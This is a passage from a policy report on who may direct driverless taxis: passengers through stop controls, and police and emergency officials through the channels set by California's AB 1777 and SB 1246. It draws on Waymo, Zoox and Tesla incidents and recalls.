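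Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a single car, but if a phone network fails across a city, every car with the same default stops within the same few minutes. The easy parking places fill up, later cars stop in traffic lanes, and the company can't redirect any of them. SFMTA raises the possibility that after an earthquake, broken gas lines could start fires while cars are stopped on the routes that fire crews and evacuees need. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a badly handled blackout, regulators would be derelict not to demand proof that an earthquake would be handled better.

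A reasonable compromise is for a disconnected car to take no new trips, leave the main roads and park on a side street. If it carried on as normal, the company couldn't keep it out of a dangerous area at the fire department's request. The car should already carry a map of places to avoid, such as fire station exits and evacuation routes, since it can't download one while disconnected.

SB 1246 requires a company to notify local authorities immediately when a shared failure immobilises a "substantial number" of its vehicles in a way that may create a hazard. An earlier draft covered any event that could affect multiple vehicles, and the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in *SB 1246* (2026) that this could overwhelm emergency officials with notices about minor incidents. The final wording avoids that problem but doesn't say how many vehicles count as substantial, so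 each company should set a number in its own rules.

### Response time, surge capacity and default behaviour

A specification should limit the response time for nearly all requests and require it to be measured during the busiest periods. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could be accurate for a year even if hundreds of cars waited several minutes on one evening. A reasonable rule might require 95% of requests to be answered within 30 seconds and all of them within two minutes, with a shorter limit for a car blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle.

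The company also has to record these waits itself. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles must state whether several vehicles stopped at once, but according to the California State Assembly's briefing, a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it. At most about 63 of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would have qualified.

Surge capacity follows from the response limit:

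workers needed = simultaneous requests × time per request ÷ longest acceptable wait

A company needs 250 workers to answer 1,000 simultaneous requests within two minutes if each request takes 30 seconds. With 70 workers it can answer 280, so it must make sure that no single event produces more than that at once, either by letting the ADS make more decisions without remote help or by keeping fewer cars in any one area. Zoox already reduces the number of robotaxis available when its remote staff are stretched. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged, so automating this step would help, for example by stopping new trips into an area once the wait there exceeds one minute. The SFMTA filing proposes that companies rehearse their emergency plans with the city, on the road if necessary, and a rehearsal would also show whether the assumed 30 seconds is realistic.

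The car should begin its default behaviour when the longest acceptable wait runs out, even if the connection still works. It should not treat the lack of a reply as permission to cross the junction. If a company trusts its ADS to cross a junction alone when the traffic lights are out, it should grant that permission in advance, as Waymo now does in effect when it marks a blackout region. Otherwise the car should pull over before the junction or turn into a side street, and withdraw its request so that the workers can get to the cars that are still stuck.

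## Deciding what passengers may order

When a robotaxi stops waiting for remote help and pulls over, a passenger may want it to keep going, or may have wanted to get out earlier. Passengers don't drive, but they can choose where the car goes and when the ride ends. It is harder to decide how quickly the car must act when a passenger wants it to stop.

### What the buttons do

Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describe similar controls for riders. The main difference is whether the vehicle acts on a request immediately, waits until it is safe to do so, or passes the request to a person.

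| Control | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| New destination | In the app; the car changes course | Manual covers only ending the ride early | In the app |
| Pull over | When safe, unless the passenger cancels | A person confirms, then when safe | When safe |
| Help call | Goes to a person | Goes to a person | Goes to a person |
| Doors | Passenger can leave once the car has stopped safely | Screen opens them when parked safely; a person helps after a pull-over | Screen or a light pull on the lever, once stopped |
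| Emergency control | None in the guide | Overhead button calls a person | Overhead STOP button: pulls over when safe. Full pull on the door lever: stops in lane |

Zoox's support staff speak to passengers to confirm a pull-over request before the car acts on it. This catches accidental presses, but it also means the car must wait until a staff member is free, a weakness that the San Francisco blackout exposed. It would be safer for the car to start looking for a place to stop immediately and let the passenger cancel the request, as Waymo's cars do.

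Tesla's STOP button, between the two ceiling lights, ends the ride, connects the passenger to support and makes the car pull over as soon as it safely can. On a highway that may take a while, and a passenger who expects the car to brake immediately will probably think the button is broken.

The door lever is the control that stops a Cybercab in its lane. A light pull has no effect while the car is moving, but a full pull releases the door mechanically. The car then ends the trip and stops where it is as soon as it safely can, although at highway speed it may pull over instead. Tesla reserves the full pull for imminent danger, or for a ride that continues after a pull-over request. The design is odd because the passenger has to unlatch the door of a moving car to give the strongest order, when a separate button could give the same order with the door shut.

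The seat belt may be a stop control too. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for firefighters and tow crews, explains that the car disengages and parks when a passenger's belt comes unbuckled or a door stays open. The rider guide warns only that the car "might pull over or cancel the ride" if passengers misuse their belts. Neither guide gives a speed above which unbuckling has a different effect. An authority table should list every passenger action that stops the car, including those the passenger wouldn't think of as orders.

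### The joystick on the Cybercab's screen

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and gives passengers no way to take control in an emergency, as Fortune (2026) reported when the service opened in Austin on 3 September 2026. Four days later, a passenger, Matthew Skrzypczak, posted a video of a virtual joystick on the car's touchscreen. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually* (2026) describes a driving panel on the left of the screen, with a prompt to close the doors, and the car's camera view on the right.

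Skrzypczak tried to drive the car with the on-screen joystick. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, neither he nor David Moss, who posted a similar video, could make the car move. The reason is unclear. If the software blocked them because they lacked permission, the safeguard worked. But if the car was only waiting for someone to close a door, the next passenger to find the joystick might be able to drive.

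The manual driving mode seems to be for staff and emergency crews. Teslarati describes an "Enable Manual Drive" setting that lets fleet operators and technicians move the car, typically at less than 2 mph. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* says emergency responders can request control from the company to move a car briefly to a safer place. They must be in uniform and ready to show identification to an exterior camera.

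Passengers shouldn't have the joystick, even at walking pace. Whoever uses it is driving, and the company doesn't know whether a passenger is sober or has a licence. The side cameras in the video also appeared to be frozen on an earlier location, a serious fault in a car without mirrors. The best argument for the joystick is that a passenger could use it to move a car that has stalled on a railway crossing and has no connection to the company. But driving 20 metres at 2 mph takes about 22 seconds, and most people could get out and move clear in that time.

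### Why a passenger should be able to stop the car

A passenger who agrees to a ride can withdraw that consent. A taxi driver who keeps driving for no good reason after a passenger asks to get out could face a claim of false imprisonment. A robotaxi company shouldn't have more power to hold people than a taxi driver has.

In December 2024, a Waymo in Arizona repeatedly circled a car park with Mike Johns inside. He called for help, but the person who answered could not immediately make the car pull over, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The car was moving slowly and stopping there would have inconvenienced hardly anyone, so there was no safety reason to keep him in it. Being able to call a support worker is a poor substitute for a stop button if the worker can't stop the car.

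Passengers can also feel trapped in a car that has already stopped. InsideEVs' *‘Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone ‘Trapped’ Inside a Waymo* describes riders who pressed "pull over" and complained that the car wouldn't let them out while other drivers honked. One said the doors opened only after she threatened to criticise the company on social media. Waymo replied that the riders could have left safely at any time and that its staff never unlocked the door remotely. These accounts could both be honest if the riders didn't know how to open the doors. As soon as the car stops, the screen should tell passengers that they can leave and how to get out.

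A passenger who feels sick needs the car to stop soon, but one with chest pains may be better off if it keeps going to a hospital or a place an ambulance can reach. The passenger should be able to choose between stopping and a new destination, with a person on the line to help.

Passengers also notice things that the sensors miss, such as smoke in the cabin, a coat caught in the door or, most importantly, a bump under the floor. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* says that a car stops in its lane when it detects a collision, and advises passengers to tap "Pull Over" if it is still moving afterwards. But pulling over could drag someone trapped underneath, as happened in the Cruise crash. A passenger who thinks the car has hit someone needs a control that makes it stop where it is.

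When Tesla launched its robotaxi service with Model Y cars in 2025, passengers had "Pull Over" and "Support" buttons, and the employee in the front seat also had a "Stop in Lane" button, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla’s New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*. On one ride in Austin, a delivery truck began to reverse as the car turned into a space behind it, and the employee pressed "Stop in Lane". Not Tesla App's *Tesla’s ‘Project Halo’ Revealed* suggests that this may have avoided a collision. A passenger with the same button could have stopped the car if they had noticed the truck, but most passengers aren't watching the road and nobody should rely on them to.

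### Why the car shouldn't always stop at once

A passenger may press the stop button over something as minor as a spilled drink, but a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous to everyone behind it and to any passenger who steps out. If a vehicle comes along the lane every two seconds, a five-minute stop forces 150 drivers to brake or swerve.

It helps to write the decision down. Let p be the chance that the request is urgent, D the expected harm from delay if it is, and S the expected harm from stopping in that spot. An immediate stop is worthwhile when

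p × D > S

In a car park S is close to zero, so the car should stop even if nearly every press is a joke or a mistake. On a motorway S is large, and a button press alone is weak evidence of an emergency. The car usually can't estimate p well, but it can identify the kind of road it is on, so a rule based mainly on the road is more practical than one that depends on judging whether the passenger is serious.

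One freeway ride shows why a passenger's request to stop is hard to handle on a motorway. In Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying*, a rider described a Waymo that swerved round large trucks, entered a closed road and sped away from police before a remote worker reportedly intervened. The company announced on 21 May 2026 that it was temporarily halting freeway trips to work on its software. The passenger had good reason to want to stop, but Waymo had designed its cars to leave the freeway when they need to stop, instead of using the shoulder, according to the newsletter FutureParty. If the ADS is driving badly, the trip to the next exit is itself a risk. A passenger who reports dangerous driving should therefore get a human's attention at once, and the car should slow down in the meantime if the traffic allows it.

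An attacker may want the car to stop. In October 2024, two pedestrians stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the passenger's phone number. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* quotes Waymo as saying that a threatened rider can contact 911 or support, change the destination, or pull over. The last two don't help much when the car can't move. The passenger needs the doors to stay locked from outside and the car to leave as soon as there is a clear way out, in reverse if necessary. A remote worker could look for that way out and could also address the people in the road, using a tool described in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) that plays messages through the car's external speakers. The car must still not drive at them, because a passenger's fear is a good reason to leave by any safe route but can't authorise the ADS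 to hit someone.

For the same reason, people outside the car shouldn't be able to use the passenger's controls. If a stranger could open the doors of a stopped robotaxi, or cancel the trip with a button on its side, a robber could stop the car by standing in front of it and then use those controls to reach the passengers.

A drunk adult is still entitled to end the ride, so the car shouldn't hold them until they sober up. But because they are more likely to step into traffic, the car should be stricter about where it lets them out.

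Sleeping passengers can't give orders. The Star reported that Los Angeles firefighters woke one in 2025. He was in no evident danger. When a car arrives with someone asleep, it should turn up the cabin lights and sound, then have a worker call through the speakers and look at the cabin camera. If the passenger doesn't respond after a few minutes, the worker should call for medical help, because the camera can't reliably distinguish sleep from an overdose. Unless the car is blocking traffic, it should stay where it is so that responders can find it.

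Children travelling alone are the hardest case, because a stop can leave a child on an unfamiliar street. Companies mostly try to avoid the problem by not letting children ride alone. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* bar children under 13 entirely and allow those aged 13 to 17 only as guests, with a parent's consent. In California, Waymo supported its safety plan with further information on how it prevents minors from riding alone, according to a status letter from the utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* leaves the requirements for carrying unaccompanied minors to a later decision.

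A rule is needed even with a ban, because children may ride anyway, as two 15-year-olds did in the car that Waymo disabled in San Mateo. If a child presses the button, the car should stop as it would for an adult, but a person should come on the line immediately, encourage the child to stay inside and contact a parent. The doors should still open from inside, because being locked in a burning car is worse for a child than getting out in the wrong street.

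### What trains do when a passenger pulls the alarm

Railways have dealt with stop requests from passengers for well over a century. On many older trains, pulling the emergency handle applied the brakes directly. This protects someone being dragged by a door, but it can be disastrous if the train is on fire in a tunnel, because passengers then have to walk out through smoke and firefighters have a long way to go to reach them.

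Many modern trains therefore let the driver delay the stop. Under the European Union's technical specification for locomotives and passenger rolling stock, adopted in 2014, the alarm alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver acknowledges it within about ten seconds. A driver who acknowledges the alarm can continue to a station or out of the tunnel, and can usually talk to the passenger on the way.

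When a train is at a platform or just leaving one, however, the alarm applies the brakes directly, and the driver can't release them until the train has stopped. That makes sense because a trapped coat or arm is a likely emergency there, every extra metre the train moves makes it worse, and a platform is a good place to get off.

On a motorway, as in a tunnel, the next good place to stop may be some way ahead. Stopping in a live lane is in one respect more dangerous than stopping on open railway track, because signals normally keep the next train away from a stationary one and nothing equivalent protects a car. In a city, a car can usually leave the motorway within a couple of minutes, since at 65 mph it covers two miles in about 1 minute 50 seconds. That delay is acceptable when a passenger feels sick, but not when a seat is on fire.

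The ten-second limit is also worth copying. A train may delay stopping because somebody has accepted the alarm, and it stops if nobody does so within ten seconds. A robotaxi has no driver to accept a stop request, but the ADS can give the passenger a place and a time, such as "next exit, 70 seconds", and start stopping before it gets there if the time runs out. A robotaxi pulling away from the kerb should treat a stop request as a train treats an alarm at a platform.

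### When the passenger owns the car

The owner of a driverless car has more authority over it than a customer has over a driverless taxi. The owner can decide who uses the car, where it may go and whether it waits outside a shop for an hour, without a fleet company's consent. Most of these powers come from owning the car, so the owner has them even when not riding in it.

Ownership shouldn't give anyone a stronger right to stop on a motorway, because the danger to other drivers is the same whoever owns the car. It also shouldn't let an owner outside the car overrule a passenger who wants to get out. Suppose a woman travelling in her husband's car asks it to stop so she can get out, and he cancels the request from his phone. A car that obeyed him would help him confine her. The owner may refuse to let her choose a new destination, but every occupant should be able to end the ride and leave.

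An owner who lends a car to a teenager has a better claim to limit what the passenger orders. A parent might reasonably fix the destination, or ask for a call whenever the car stops early. But a parent watching from home can't tell whether there is smoke in the cabin, so the teenager should be able to stop the car without permission.

Some private cars will also have a steering wheel, so the ADS must determine when to hand over control. J3016 lets a Level 4 system delay the handover in a tight curve, for example. The system should also be able to refuse an owner who appears drunk or half asleep, and offer to pull over instead. It could refuse a sober owner by mistake, which would be annoying, but an unnecessary stop at the kerb does much less harm than a drunk driver. Unlike a fleet car, a private car may have no support staff to settle such disputes, so somebody has to decide before the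 car is sold who will answer its emergency calls.

### Riders who can't use a given control

A stop button gives passengers authority only if they can find, reach and operate it. The accessibility company Evinced describes a Zoox ride by a blind woman, Lucy Greco. The only Braille label in the cabin was on the overhead emergency button, and the light pressure of her fingers as she read it triggered a call. Staff asked her not to press it again except in an emergency. Putting the Braille beside the button, or requiring a longer press, would prevent such accidental calls.

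Other designs also exclude some passengers. A passenger who can't raise an arm can't reach a button in the ceiling, and the Cybercab's door lever needs a firm upward pull. Zoox confirms pull-over requests by voice, so a deaf passenger may not know that anyone is waiting for an answer. If the passenger doesn't answer, the request should therefore count as confirmed. Every car needs at least two ways to order a stop, such as a physical button within reach of the seat and a control in the phone app. Voice assistants could provide another, but they shouldn't be the only way because the software may mishear a shout.

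Where the car stops also matters. Benzinga reports that in May 2026 Waymo ended Sam Schwartz's ride early in San Francisco because of a planned protest, and its support staff suggested an Uber or a Lyft. He had to walk back to his hotel with his wife, who has difficulty walking long distances. Waymo refunded the fare. A kerb without a ramp may be safe for most people but useless to a wheelchair user. Passengers should be able to record such needs in advance, and a company that ends a trip for its own reasons should arrange the rest of the journey before asking anyone to get out.

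### A graded rule for stop requests

A workable scheme needs two controls. "Pull over" is for a passenger who wants to leave, and "Stop now" is for one who believes someone is in danger. "Stop now" should have a cover or need a two-second press, so that a child can't trigger it by accident.

| Where the car is | "Pull over" | "Stop now" |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling away from the kerb, or in a car park | Stops at once | Stops at once |
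| Street with a limit up to 25 mph | Next safe kerb | Stops at once, in the lane if necessary |
| Faster road with junctions | Next safe kerb or side street | Out of traffic within 30 seconds, otherwise in the lane |
| Motorway | Next exit | Next exit or a usable hard shoulder, whichever comes first |
| Tunnel, narrow bridge or railway crossing | First safe place beyond it | First safe place beyond it |

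The speeds and times are judgements, and a company should test them against its own records. Even on a 25 mph street, "at once" should mean firm, controlled braking. At 3 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 141 metres from 65 mph.

Two emergencies override the table. If a passenger reports that someone may be under the car or caught in a door, the car stops where it is, on any road, turns on its hazard lights and stays there, as it would after a collision. If there is a fire on board, the car stops as soon as the passengers can get out without stepping into fast traffic, but if it is in a tunnel and can still drive, it drives out first. A passenger should be able to report either emergency with one press after "Stop now", without first having to explain it to a call centre.

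The remaining rules apply on every road:

- The passenger doesn't have to give a reason, and the car doesn't wait for a remote worker's approval.
- The screen and speakers give the stopping place and the expected time within a second or two.
- If the car misses that time by more than 30 seconds, it treats "Pull over" as "Stop now", and alerts a person.
- The passenger can cancel "Pull over". After "Stop now", the car sets off again only once a person has spoken to the passengers or checked the cabin.
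- A remote worker may choose a nearer or safer stopping place, but may not cancel the stop.
- Any passenger can stop the car, and those who want to get out can do so before it leaves with the others.

Some people will press "Stop now" for fun. The company can charge them or close their accounts afterwards, as it would if they damaged the seats. But it shouldn't disable the button during the ride, because someone who has raised two false alarms can still have a heart attack.

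## Obeying police, firefighters and road crews

The company has already let a passenger into the car, so the car has little need to check who they are when they give an order. A police officer who wants a robotaxi to turn round is usually a stranger standing in the road. The car has to detect the officer, interpret the gesture and decide whether this person has the right to give the order, often within a few seconds.

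### Five channels and the California rule for each

California has no special rule on how an ADS must interpret signals such as a raised hand, a patrol car's lights or a row of cones. The duty to obey is indirect, because the Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a uniformed officer's lawful signals, and the DMV's April 2026 rules require manufacturers to certify that their ADS is designed to obey the Code.

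The other four channels come from AB 1777, whose duties took effect on 1 July 2026. SB 1246, the law that amends it, repeats them in full.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and cones | Officers and road crews | Design the ADS to obey the Vehicle Code |
| Voice link on the car | Emergency officials near the car | Connect them to a person within 30 seconds |
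| Emergency telephone line | Emergency officials anywhere | Pick up within 30 seconds, at any hour when its cars are on the road |
| Area-closure message | Emergency officials anywhere | Direct the fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Override controls in the car | Police and firefighters, in an emergency | Give access and training, if the car has such controls |

The person who answers the voice link or telephone must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The 30-second limit on answering would have helped the dispatchers who waited on hold during the San Francisco blackout, but it doesn't cover how long the car may take to move after someone answers.

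The statute calls an area closure an "emergency geofencing message". An official can send one by any commonly available means and can identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. The message must give an initial duration, which the official can extend. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. The two-minute deadline applies only to the company's instruction to its fleet, and the statute sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to give an agency what it needs to start sending messages, so a fire department that first asks during a fire may not be able to send one in time.

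Some people who direct traffic have fewer ways than others to direct an autonomous vehicle. The override clause names police and firefighters but not paramedics, so an ambulance crew behind a stalled robotaxi would have to use the voice link. Heavy trucks are exempt from the voice link and the override duty. The definition of an emergency official doesn't mention a private contractor's flagger at roadworks, who in practice has little more than a paddle, a vest and some cones to direct the vehicle with.

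Signals are also the only channel fast enough for a car that is already close. At 65 mph, a car travels about 870 metres in the 30 seconds the company has to answer a call, and 3.5 kilometres in the two minutes it has to pass on an area closure. Unlike these slower channels, a hand signal leaves almost no time to check who is giving the order.

### What changes in July 2028

SB 1246 adds to these duties from 1 July 2028. A stricter version, which the Assembly Committee on Transportation analysed in June, would have required every commercial driverless vehicle to have override controls that met a standard approved by the Highway Patrol. The committee warned that federal law might not allow a state to set such design rules. It also noted that Waymo vehicles already have built-in override controls, while Zoox vehicles have no steering wheel.

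For commercial vehicles without manual controls, such as the Zoox, the enacted law relies on remote staff. They must be able to do three things: put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, make it move as an official directs, and turn it off and keep it still until an official says otherwise. The DMV may not permit the deployment of a vehicle that does not meet this requirement. Police officers will give instructions to the remote staff, who will operate the vehicle. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises this as "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials", which could suggest that officers will operate the vehicle remotely themselves.

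When remote staff can't solve the problem, someone has to go to the car. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no legal duty to provide help at the scene, which could leave city crews to deal with a stuck car. From 2028, companies must send local technicians on request, and those technicians must have the authority and the means to drive or tow the car away. The DMV must publish guidelines on reasonable arrival times by the day the law takes effect. For these purposes, the law also counts public traffic-control and parking-enforcement staff as emergency officials.

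A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch a technician or to notify it of a fleetwide failure. It can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the officer requests a technician, so time already spent on the voice link doesn't count. An officer would do better to request one at the outset and cancel if the car moves.

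The law also requires companies to acknowledge an area-closure message within two minutes. Until they do, the official who sent it may not know whether anyone has read it.

### Closed lanes and a traffic break in November 2026

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway work zones near Phoenix six times in April, and that seven drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that some cars failed to recognise the work zone and some prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles the wrongly ranked rules behind the school bus recall. Waymo began updating its software on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and later resumed freeway trips.

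In early November, three Waymos entered an active work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. This is the incident in the video that Woodard described. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the two events to 5 and 6 November, but they may have happened a few days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts both in the previous week, and Waymo's recall documents list three closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

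On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones where people were present, even after earlier corrective measures. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, which a permit suspension would have prevented.

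The restriction became public on 17 November, and Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company still planned to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

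Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, besides the three on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns junctions where a person is directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software for that fault on 6 November.

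At the end of November Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and its only interim measure was to keep the cars off freeways. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and has given no date. The junction update, as Waymo described it, doesn't cover a traffic break on a freeway, so the second recall does not resolve the Interstate 280 problem.

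### Why these orders are hard to read

An officer's signal often contradicts everything else the car detects. The officer may wave traffic through a red light or hold it at a green one. The ADS has to follow the officer instead of the light, then go back to following the light as soon as the officer leaves.

A traffic break is harder still because it involves no sign or gesture. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in traffic so that crews can clear debris or a crash. Hogan had never heard of the practice before he first encountered it, but guessed that he should slow down and stay behind. An ADS that has only learned to pass slow vehicles safely might treat the same patrol car as an obstacle with a free lane beside it.

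The car also has to work out whom the signal is for. An officer's wave may be meant for a pedestrian or for the car behind. The officer may also be mistaken and send a car down a street that another crew has just closed.

Hogan adds that the person who waves a robotaxi through a red light may not be a police officer, and that a police detour may lead onto a highway where the car isn't allowed. The detour problem became a practical question in California on 11 November. If an officer directs all traffic up a freeway ramp, a driverless Waymo can't obey both the officer and the DMV. It should stop before the ramp, out of the way if possible, and have a remote worker explain the problem over the voice link. The officer can then send it another way or have it parked.

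### Checking that an official is an official

Neither AB 1777 nor SB 1246 specifies how a company should check that someone is an official, so each company has to write its own procedure. The right procedure depends on how the person makes contact.

The ADS must judge whether a hand signal comes from an official mostly by appearance, such as a uniform, a marked car with its lights on, or a person standing where an officer would stand. Because officials are rare, many of the people that even a good classifier accepts as officials will not be. As an invented example, suppose that for every 100 officials who signal to a fleet's cars, 10,000 other people gesture near the cars. If the software recognises 99 of the officials and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, it accepts 99 officials and 100 other people, so about half of those it accepts are not officials. Any classifier has the same difficulty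 when almost everyone it assesses is a bystander.

A remote worker can improve on this by talking to the person. Tesla's check of uniform and identification through an exterior camera deters casual pranksters, but a worker who may live in another country can't be expected to know the badge of every police department in California, let alone spot a forged one. A better check is to take the officer's name and agency, then call that agency's dispatch centre on a number the company already holds and ask whether it has someone at that junction. The call takes a minute or two, so it suits a stationary car.

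The same method works for the telephone line, where a caller can fake the number on the screen. For area closures, the company can do most of the checking in advance. An agency has to contact the company before sending its first message, and the company can use that exchange to set up named accounts and a secure login. The law lets officials use any commonly available means of communication, so the company can't ignore a message from an unknown address. It could start diverting the cars nearest the area while it calls the agency back. The company should require more proof before acting on larger closures, because a false closure of a few blocks does little damage in five minutes, but one that covers a whole city could strand thousands of passengers.

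Patrol cars could also broadcast a signed digital message, like the warnings that some school buses can send. A valid signature would be far better evidence of authority than a uniform. But as with the buses, a missing signal would prove nothing, and the system wouldn't help an officer on foot.

### Stopping on weak evidence

A car shouldn't need the same proof for every order. Let q be the chance that the person is a real official, I the harm from ignoring a real one, and F the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying is the better choice when

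q × I > (1 − q) × F, or q > F ÷ (I + F)

A car that ignores a real order to stop on a city street may hit a fire hose or an injured person, while one that obeys a fake order delays its passenger by a minute. If the first harm (I) is 50 times the second (F), the car should stop when there is even a 2% chance that the order is genuine. The harms are reversed for an order to drive through a red light, because a car that ignores a real officer merely holds up traffic, but one that obeys a prankster may drive into a crossing lorry. If F is 50 times I, the car needs to be 98% sure that the order is genuine before it obeys. The classifier in the earlier example, which is right about half the time, is good enough for the first order but not for the second.

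An autonomous vehicle should generally obey an unconfirmed order to stop but not an unconfirmed order to proceed. Once people learn that a robotaxi stops for anyone in a reflective vest, more of them will abuse this, some as a joke and a few to rob the passengers. But they can already stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it, so the vest gives them little extra power. The car should alert a remote worker as soon as it obeys. Once the worker has good reason to think the person is an impostor, the car should respond as it would to anyone else who blocks its way.

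Stopping can also be the wrong response to a real order. On Interstate 280, the police wanted traffic to slow down and stay behind them, and a car that stopped in its lane might have caused a crash. On a freeway, the cautious way to obey a patrol car with its lights on is to match its speed and not pass.

Some orders to move are urgent too, as when a firefighter waves a car out of the path of a fire engine. The car can creep a few metres without confirmation if its sensors show that the space is empty, because obeying an impostor would then do hardly any harm. Crossing a junction against the light is riskier because the car depends on the officer to hold back other traffic.

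| Order | Before anyone has confirmed it | After confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or stay behind | Obey, if stopping there is safe | Stay until an official releases the car |
| Move aside | Creep into space that the sensors show is clear | Move as far as the official asks, along a clear path |
| Go through a red light | Wait and alert a remote worker | Enter slowly and give way to crossing traffic |
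| Drive into a closed road | Wait and alert a remote worker | Follow the official's route at walking pace |

An order to stop should last until the officer signals otherwise or has clearly left. In the collision behind Waymo's junction recall, the car seems to have stopped following the order when it lost sight of the officer. A 12-metre bus crossing at 4 metres a second hides an officer for three seconds, and no human driver would take that as permission to go. Permission to go should lapse as soon as the officer disappears from view, because the officer's next signal may be to stop.

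### Police control of a car with someone inside

If an officer tells a taxi driver to take a passenger to the police station, the driver can ask why, and the passenger can object to both of them. In a robotaxi, the officer could give the same instruction to a remote worker, and the passenger might learn of it only when the car left its route. Someone posing as an officer could abduct a passenger without touching them by deceiving the remote worker.

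The California statutes have no separate rules for occupied cars. They require that remote staff be able to move a car "as directed by an emergency response official", and don't limit how far or where. AB 1777 allows override controls and area closures only in emergencies, which it defines as sudden, unexpected occurrences that demand immediate action. It doesn't place that condition on what an official may ask for by telephone. The statutes require companies to be able to carry out these directions but don't say that they must carry out every one, which leaves room for a company to set its own limits.

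A company can't sensibly refuse all orders to move occupied cars. A robotaxi with a sleeping passenger may be blocking an ambulance, and it should be able to pull forward without anyone having to wake him first. An official should be able to stop an occupied car, hold it, and have it moved the shortest distance that clears the way or gets the passenger out of danger. The short distance separates this from an abduction. Taking the passenger to a new destination should need the passenger's agreement. The main exception is an evacuation, when the car may have to drive several miles and there may be no time to ask. Even then, it should head for safety and let people out there.

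Police may object that this gives up a safe way to arrest someone, since driving a shooting suspect to a secure yard in a robotaxi could be less dangerous than surrounding the car in a busy street. In most such cases stopping the car is enough, and officers can come to it, as they did in San Mateo. If they need it somewhere else, the company should require a request from a supervisor, confirmed through the dispatch centre, and keep a record that a court can examine. Under US constitutional law, a traffic stop is a seizure of the passengers as well as the driver, so a court would probably examine a police request to drive a passenger elsewhere at least as closely.

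Passengers should still be able to open the doors from inside while the police hold a car. An officer at the scene can order a passenger to stay put and answer for that decision in person, but if a remote worker locks the doors at an officer's request, the passenger is trapped with nobody there to hear a complaint. SB 1246 will let officials have some cars turned off until further notice, and in a heatwave a car without air conditioning can become dangerous within minutes. Before a worker turns off an occupied car or puts it in neutral, they should check the cabin, tell the passengers who gave the order and why, and help them out if it is safe to leave.

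Officials could misuse area closures more quietly. A police department that wanted to keep people away from a demonstration could send a message closing the streets around it to robotaxis, and passengers would see only that the app refused their destination. The statute gives no clear basis for such a message, since a planned march is hardly a sudden, unexpected occurrence. But an official has to state only a place and a duration, not a reason, and a company with two minutes to respond can't investigate. The company should obey, record who sent the message, and publish a list of closures afterwards so that other people can ask what the emergency was.

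## Turning spoken orders into permitted actions

Buttons such as "Pull over" limit a passenger to a short list of orders that the designers wrote and tested beforehand. When a passenger can say anything, the software has to work out whether the words are an order and, if so, which one.

Spoken orders are often vague. "Turn right here" might mean the next street or the driveway beside the car. At 25 mph the car covers 11 metres every second, so it is in a different place by the time the speaker finishes the sentence.

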